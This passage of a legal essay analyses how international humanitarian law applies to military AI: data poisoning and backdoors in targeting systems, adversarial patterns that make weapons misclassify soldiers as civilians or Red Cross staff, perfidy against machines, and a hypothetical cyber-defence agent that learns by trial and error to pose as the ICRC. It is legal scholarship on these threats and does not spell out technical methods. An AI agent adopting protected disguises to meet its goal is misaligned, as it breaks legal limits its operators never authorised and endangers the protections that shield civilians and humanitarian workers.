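Kwik's 2025 chapter is more useful at that point because it concerns what commanders do after the first failure. In one of his hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians in a month because a local clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, makes the system misidentify them. The failure resembles that of the guns and the turtles, although no enemy causes it. Several platoons see such errors, but each commander may dismiss a single report as a fluke. If the platoons shared their reports with each other and their superiors, someone could notice that the victims were local civilians and intervene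 before the month was over, even without knowing the cause. Kwik therefore wants forces to track civilian harm after each use and report it to other units and up the chain of command. He also wants AI systems to log what they sense and how they respond, as a flight recorder does.

Kwik acknowledges that military doctrine already recommends much of this and that armies often fail to do it. He cites Hathaway and Khan, who found that the United States puts too few resources into collecting data after strikes. Most assessments cover whether the strike achieved its military objective, and few cover civilian harm.

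Even a force that did everything Kwik recommends would learn only from harm that had already happened. Those lessons are valuable against a trick that an opponent repeats, such as handing out figurines in one town after another, but they offer little protection against a backdoor that the opponent saves for a single battle.

Kwik returned to the commander's position in a talk to military lawyers in Brussels in June 2026. The slides, *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026), list "adversary activity" among the circumstances that affect whether an AI system is lawful to use, along with the type of environment and the presence of civilians. Kwik challenges the claim that a system unable to distinguish civilians from military targets is always unlawful by asking what happens if someone uses it in a desert. By the same reasoning, a gun that figurines can fool is far less dangerous where nobody lives.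 Kwik also presented a toolkit that gives developers, evaluators, commanders and operators a shared list of such factors, including how long users take to notice the harm a system has done, and shows which combinations are dangerous. Kwik planned to release the toolkit openly in the last quarter of 2026.

### Poisoning before a war

All these duties except weapon review apply only in armed conflict, but an opponent may poison data years before one begins. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* that poisoning happens mainly in peacetime, before IHL applies, and that harm that appears later in a war does not "pull IHL backward in time" to cover the original act.

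White thinks that IHL copes fairly well once fighting has begun. Kwik doubts that ordinary poisoning will often count as an attack even in wartime, which is a reason to be less confident. Both agree that poisoning is hard to regulate because of the delay between the act and the harm. White adds that it differs from traditional sabotage, such as contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, because military and civilian systems share data. Poisoned data can spread to systems that nobody meant to affect, and may be impossible to remove completely. Human rights law may cover some of this, but White points out that it is limited when a state acts abroad or when nobody can prove who was responsible.

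White therefore turns to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to principles of humanity in cases no specific rule covers. On the orthodox view, the clause is part of the law of war and, like the rest of that law, does not apply in peacetime. White wants to test that assumption. The clause refers to "cases not covered" rather than to war as such, and the International Court of Justice drew on it in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. White would ask whether harm to civilians is foreseeable, how essential the affected system is to them, and whether the damage can be reversed.

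He concedes that the clause gives no precise rules and doesn't solve the problems of proof and enforcement. The wording also helps him less than he suggests, because the version in AP I protects "civilians and combatants", and combatants exist only in war. His argument is a good reason for restraint but a weak basis for calling peacetime poisoning unlawful.

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, takes a much more permissive view. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), he argues that the United States may covertly poison an adversary's military AI in peacetime under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires the president to approve covert action and Congress to receive notice of it. His argument concerns authority under American law and doesn't settle what international law permits.

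Conti would nevertheless apply the law of war's principles as policy. Planners would target only AI systems tied to military objectives, seek a concrete military advantage, and confine the effects to clearly defined military situations so that civilians do not suffer later. Conti asks more of the poisoner than Kwik does in one respect, because planners would have to consider hypothetical future uses of a system even before a war started. But a government can abandon a policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. Conti also treats the risk of a corrupted system killing civilians as largely a threat to American legitimacy.

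Peacetime international law puts some limits on data poisoning. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, examine these limits in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, using the example of US operations against the data behind China's AI research. They think poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits. A separate rule forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Whether poisoning breaks that rule depends largely on its purpose. An attempt to dictate China's choices might be coercion, but a narrower operation might not be. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself and conclude that international law does not rule out such operations, though they do not advocate them.

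Their example is research data, not a weapon that will later fire in a town. They accept that some cyber sabotage can amount to force, so data poisoning that predictably led to deaths would be harder to defend. Boothby takes a compatible view in his 2026 Lieber Institute post, where he says that non-forceful steps to stop another state from using AI-enabled force against one's own are not in themselves a use of force if no third state suffers. He also reports that Kwik has obtained funding for a project covering human rights law, the law on resorting to force and the law of war.

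Kwik's existing account covers only some of these cases. The deployer must review its weapons under Article 36 even in peacetime, and owes civilians all the wartime duties once fighting starts. The poisoner has no matching duty under IHL before the war. If it planted a backdoor, it still has to present the trigger to activate it, and doing so during the war is a new act to which Kwik's test can apply. Ordinary poisoning requires no such wartime act. If the deployer could not have found the flaw, its weapon might then kill civilians without either side having broken IHL, which is the kind of gap Kwik set out to close.

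One might argue that the duty of constant care obliges the poisoner, once war begins, to act on what it knows about a system now operating among civilians. This could mean warning the enemy that its weapon is defective, but Kwik does not claim that the duty goes that far.

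## Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

Tricks that make a weapon hold its fire don't count as attacks in Kwik's table, and they usually endanger civilians less than tricks that make it shoot. They may still be unlawful if they work by imitating someone the law protects. An army that can't trust a white flag or a red cross will sooner or later shoot at real ones, and the ban on perfidy exists to prevent that. But the drafters of AP I were thinking of people deceiving people, and lawyers disagree about whether the ban applies when a trick fools only a machine.

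### What Article 37 requires

The dispute is about how to read Article 37(1), which defines perfidy as acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary to lead him to believe" that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, with intent to betray that confidence. "Adversary" here means the deceived side, which in the cases below is the deployer.

Much of the definition still fits if the trick fools a machine instead of a soldier. The people behind it can intend a betrayal and imitate a legally protected sign, and their enemies can die as a result. The words that may not fit are "confidence", "believe" and "adversary". A classifier calculates which label best fits its input, which is hard to describe as trust or as a belief about legal duties. An adversary also seems to be a person or group, not a piece of their equipment.

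The people deceived and the people killed need not be the same. *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (Price, 2020), by a US Marine Corps lawyer, discusses an example from the Tallinn Manual 2.0 in which a unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender and then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept it. The ambush is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email, because the email deceived whoever sent them. A trick that fools a sensor and kills the soldiers relying on it could therefore also be perfidy, unless the law requires the trick to deceive a person.

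The manual's experts split on whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy. In their test case, malware disguised as a legitimate update enters an enemy official's pacemaker and kills the official. According to Price, the majority thought this was perfidy, and the others replied that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

Whether Article 37(1) forbids a deception also depends on the outcome. In *Law-of-War Perfidy*, Sean Watts (2014) calls it "simple perfidy" to betray an enemy's confidence in legal protection for military advantage without killing, injuring or capturing anyone. Price gives the example of sending a few soldiers out under a flag of truce merely to delay the enemy. Article 37(1) doesn't forbid this, but a separate rule against misusing the flag does.

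### Kwik's change of position

In his preliminary thoughts on perfidy in a 2024 article, Kwik said that whether a machine can be a victim depends on who "an adversary" is. If an AI system is an extension of the deployer's will, then fooling the system fools the deployer. Kwik preferred to read "an adversary" as a human. On this reading, nobody can fool a machine, because it only executes its programming. He thought perfidy would be easier to argue if a false label convinced an operator that a target was protected and the operator cancelled the strike, since the trick would then have deceived a person.

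That October, he left the question open in his Lieber Institute post. In December 2025, he and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, published *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* in Articles of War. There they attributed to "some" the view that only humans can be victims of perfidy.

In June 2026, Kwik, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei took the opposite position in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in Articles of War. "The law does not require a human to be deceived", they write. In their view, it is enough that a machine withholds fire because of a false sign of protection and that the enemy exploits this restraint to harm people. They would treat machines that stand in for human decision-makers as extensions of human decision-making. Kwik described essentially this reading in 2024 but declined to adopt it.

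The post cites the 2024 article, partly for the point that a human-only reading would leave a gap in the law, without mentioning that Kwik had preferred that reading or announcing a change of view. A joint post may reflect some compromise, but this one says without reservation that deliberate perfidy between AI systems "fits comfortably" within the existing ban. The 2024 article is therefore no longer a reliable guide to Kwik's view of perfidy.

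Velenczei changed her position too. Ten months earlier, in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), she had concluded that an autonomous AI's capacity to be deceived within the meaning of Article 37(1) was "highly limited, if not impossible" on current understandings.

The joint post opens with a convoy on a contested highway at dusk. An AI surveillance platform classifies it as medical because the vehicles emit humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a protected registry. A second system, which controls the weapons, holds fire because of that classification, without any person having misread a sign. Minutes later, the convoy, which consists of uncrewed carriers, releases attack drones that kill or injure defenders.

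The proposed definition of this kind of perfidy has four requirements. The attacker must simulate a protected cue, as the convoy does with its codes. The deception must target the way the enemy's AI recognises things, whether or not it would also fool a person. It must make the system behave as the law requires towards a protected person or object, for instance by withholding fire. The attacker must then exploit that compliance to harm people. The definition covers only deliberate bad faith by the people who design or operate the deceiving system, and excludes tricks that an AI discovers for itself.

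### The wording against the purpose

Price makes the fullest case that only people can be deceived. "Computers do not have beliefs", he writes, and they make no judgments about legal protection. Article 37 refers to killing or injuring the adversary, and an object can't be killed or injured. The American rule for military commissions and the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes are more explicit, since both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". The June 2026 post doesn't address that wording. Even if its reading of the treaty is right, a prosecutor at the court might still have to prove that the accused deceived a human being.

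Boothby's *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025) raises the same difficulty. In one of its cases, as Velenczei retells it, an army programs an AI weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy abuses this rule to attack personnel. The enemy has invited confidence, but it is doubtful that a programmed system can form the belief that perfidy requires. The Articles of War post of June 2026 cites Boothby on this point and concedes that an AI system neither believes nor trusts.

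White, Kwik and Velenczei argue instead from the rule's purpose. They think the ban exists to keep signs of protection reliable enough for armies to act on, not to protect feelings of trust for their own sake. On their functional reading, a system has relied on a sign if it classifies something as protected and for that reason holds back an otherwise lawful attack, regardless of its internal processes.

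They support this with what they call a "compliance paradox". The more faithfully an army builds its AI to respect protected people, the easier it becomes for an unscrupulous enemy to exploit that AI. If the law allowed such exploitation, armies would have a strong incentive to make their systems ignore signs of protection, which would put real ambulances in greater danger. They also argue that AI is vulnerable to deception because it applies rules consistently, so an enemy can probe its behaviour and learn to predict it. A trick that works once may then work against a whole fleet. This is their response to the suggestion that AI may be harder to deceive because it feels no fear or empathy.

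Price foresaw much of this in 2020. He imagined stickers that an autonomous weapon reads as a red cross but people can't see, and accepted that armies might respond by giving up such weapons or loosening their standards. He still opposed extending perfidy to machines, and suggested widening the rule on emblems to cover images designed to look like an emblem to a machine. He compared computer systems to passwords, which the law doesn't protect because armies should guard their own. He also pointed out that malware usually hides among civilian code. If fooling a computer about civilian status were perfidy, he argued, the ban would cover so many cyber operations that states would ignore it.

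The password comparison doesn't answer the convoy example, because an army can change a stolen password, while a sign of medical protection has to stay public and constant to work, as Price himself says of emblems. The malware objection is stronger, though the 2026 definition weakens it by requiring both bad faith and harm to people.

Price's own pacemaker examples show a drawback of his position. Sending a false update is perfidy if the owner has to approve it on a phone, but not if the pacemaker accepts updates automatically or if the malware first changes the settings so that the owner is never asked. Price admits that these distinctions seem arbitrary. They also favour attackers who take more trouble to bypass human judgment.

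On balance, the argument from purpose is persuasive for the convoy, because the convoy imitates signals that real medical transports depend on. The argument still requires reading "believe" as something like "act as if", and the post cites no state that has accepted this reading. The argument is weaker when extended to signals that no person would recognise, such as apparent noise that a system reads as a medical convoy. Exposing that trick would give soldiers no new reason to distrust a red cross, though it might make them distrust their own system when it reports a medical convoy.

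### The sunglasses case

Kwik imagines an opponent that poisons a system so that it treats anyone wearing sunglasses as a civilian, and then issues sunglasses to its soldiers. In his Lieber Institute post, patterned sunglasses make an autonomous tank classify a column of soldiers as ICRC staff. He also considers patterns that only stop a system from recognising soldiers. The legal result depends on the label the system assigns, what the soldiers do next, and whether the trick deceives a person.

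| Label the system produces | The wearer only slips past | The wearer kills someone after fooling only the machine | The wearer kills someone after an operator believes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a soldier | Lawful, like camouflage | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse, if the operator simply sees no target |
| Civilian | At most simple perfidy, which Article 37(1) doesn't forbid | Not perfidy on Kwik's 2024 reading, but perfidy on the 2026 reading | Probably perfidy on both readings |
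| Red Cross staff | As for "civilian", with a possible misuse of the emblem | As for "civilian", with a possible misuse of the emblem | Probably perfidy on both readings, with a possible misuse of the emblem |

Kwik suggests the comparison with camouflage, and the contrast between machine and operator comes from his 2024 article. The rest of the table is inferred from Article 37 and the two readings. The 2026 post is mainly about AI deceiving AI, but it also says that a human pilot commits perfidy if he uses protected signals to fool an air defence system and then kills people. Its reasoning should therefore apply to soldiers in sunglasses.

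AP I treats everyone who isn't a combatant as a civilian, so if a system sorts people only into soldiers and others, labeling the wearer "not a soldier" in effect classifies them as a civilian. The comparison with camouflage therefore works best if the system detects nobody at all.

In Kwik's example, the soldiers walk up to the tank and destroy or capture it. If the tank is uncrewed and nobody else is hurt or captured, this doesn't breach Article 37(1) on either reading, because the article protects people. The 2026 definition also requires harm to people.

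A human's involvement matters only if the trick deceives that person. An operator watching the tank's video feed would see uniformed soldiers in sunglasses and have little reason to hold fire, but one who sees only the words "ICRC staff" on a screen could well be deceived. Kwik asks whether it would matter if the fooled AI were an intelligence network that commanders use to choose targets. By his 2024 reasoning it should, since a commander would then believe the false label. Deepfakes are a simpler case because the AI produces the deception and people believe it. Akkuş (2025) argues in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* that a fake video of a unit surrendering could be perfidious if it makes the enemy stop fighting and the unit then attacks.

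Kwik asked in 2024, but didn't answer, whether the soldiers also misuse the emblem when the system labels them Red Cross. The soldiers display no red cross, and the label exists only inside the deployer's system. Price's proposal to widen the emblem rule implies that the present rule doesn't cover invisible patterns. If so, soldiers could lawfully use the sunglasses to walk past the tank, provided they didn't exploit the false label to kill, injure or capture anyone.

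The opponent may also not know which label it has caused, because its technical team can see that the tank spares anyone wearing the sunglasses but can't see the tank's output. Kwik says that an intent to abuse the law is easier to establish if the opponent deliberately produces a protected label than if it would accept any label except "soldier". In his Lieber Institute post, he leaves open whether it matters that the opponent doesn't know the label.

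Ignorance probably rules out perfidy on either reading, because Article 37 requires an intent to betray confidence in legal protection. An opponent that thinks it has found a kind of camouflage has no such intent. Ignorance would be less believable if the team had designed the pattern on a copy of the tank's model, whose labels it could read. It would also be hard to believe if the team knew that the tank fired at everyone except protected people.

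### An AI that teaches itself to pose as the Red Cross

In their December 2025 Articles of War post, Kwik and Wiese describe a deception that no human planned. Armies are developing AI agents that detect cyber attacks on their networks and choose a response. Some learn by trial and error to reach a goal, such as minimising successful attacks. Such an agent might find in past data that attackers hit systems linked to the ICRC less often, or find online that the organisation has legal protection. Many such agents can already set up decoys that resemble someone else's system. If posing as the ICRC makes a law-abiding enemy attack less, doing so would serve the agent's goal.

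The authors say this is feasible because of how such agents learn and the decoys agents can already create, but they don't report any case of an agent posing as the ICRC.

Perfidy is hardly relevant here, because the agent is only defending a network and kills nobody. The relevant rule is Article 38 of AP I, which prohibits improper use of the red cross and similar emblems. Kwik and Wiese read it as an absolute ban. A breach requires neither harm nor successful deception, so it makes no difference whether the disguise fools a human analyst or an attacking AI. On their initial assessment, it also doesn't matter that the operators didn't intend or foresee the disguise.

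They base this on a commentary that says improper use is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". The quotation supports their point about who is deceived better than their point about intent, since an intended deception can still fail. Their reading also concerns a breach of the treaty, not a crime. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), a summary of the post, refers to an "accidental" war crime, but Kwik's 2024 article ties the war crime to inflicting harm by abusing the emblem.

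Another uncertainty is what counts as an emblem online. A fake website showing a red cross is a fairly clear case, but lawyers disagree about domain names, IP addresses and metadata.

Kwik and Wiese reach different conclusions about other disguises. An agent that makes a military network look civilian seems to act lawfully if it is only defending, because the law forbids posing as a civilian mainly when the aim is to kill, injure or capture. If the agent imitates an enemy network, whether it acts lawfully depends on a disputed rule about enemy insignia. On the narrow view, using them is unlawful only in support of an attack. On the broader view, using them to shield or assist military operations is also unlawful, and this would include the agent's disguise.

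As a remedy, the authors suggest that developers add training under human supervision to teach the agent which domains, signs and addresses it may not imitate. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult, partly because such agents have so many possible actions and observations.

Kwik and Wiese also want protected organisations to adopt secure digital identifiers. The ICRC is developing a digital form of its emblems for this purpose, the Authenticated Digital Emblem, which uses certificates that other systems can check. According to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* (2025), the project grew out of concern that medical and humanitarian work increasingly depends on digital systems while cyber operations have become part of war. CCDCOE has included the emblem in an exercise. Kwik and Wiese think an AI agent is extremely unlikely to be able to fake one.

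A digital emblem could also help against the false medical convoy, if weapons accepted a transponder code only with a valid certificate. It would do less against the sunglasses, which cause a classification error without presenting any credentials. An army also could not safely treat everything without a certificate as a target, since civilians are protected whether or not they carry a sign.

### Imaginary human shields

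An opponent can also exploit the rule of proportionality. Kwik describes a system that cancels a strike if it detects too many civilians near the target. The opponent causes it to falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, or to classify the soldiers guarding the compound as civilians. Either way, the system assesses the expected harm as excessive and cancels the strike.

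AP I forbids using civilians to shield military objectives. Kwik's first instinct is that imaginary civilians don't count, because the ban is meant to keep real civilians out of danger and the opponent endangers none. He compares using imaginary civilians to spreading a false rumour that families live in the empty rooms beside an arms depot. He adds that one can reasonably argue for either position, and he left the question open again in his Lieber Institute post.

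Kwik's first instinct fits the wording of the ban better, because the ban refers to the "presence or movements" of civilians, and people who don't exist have neither. The best argument against him comes from the compliance paradox, although the 2026 post doesn't apply it to human shields. If armies learn that the civilians their systems report may not exist, they may discount such reports, including accurate ones, which could endanger real civilians in later strikes.

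This doesn't make every version of the trick lawful. If the guards the system has labelled as civilians use the pause to kill the deployer's soldiers, they come close to the ordinary perfidy of fighters who pretend to be civilians. In Kwik's 2026 view, deceiving only a machine would be no defence.
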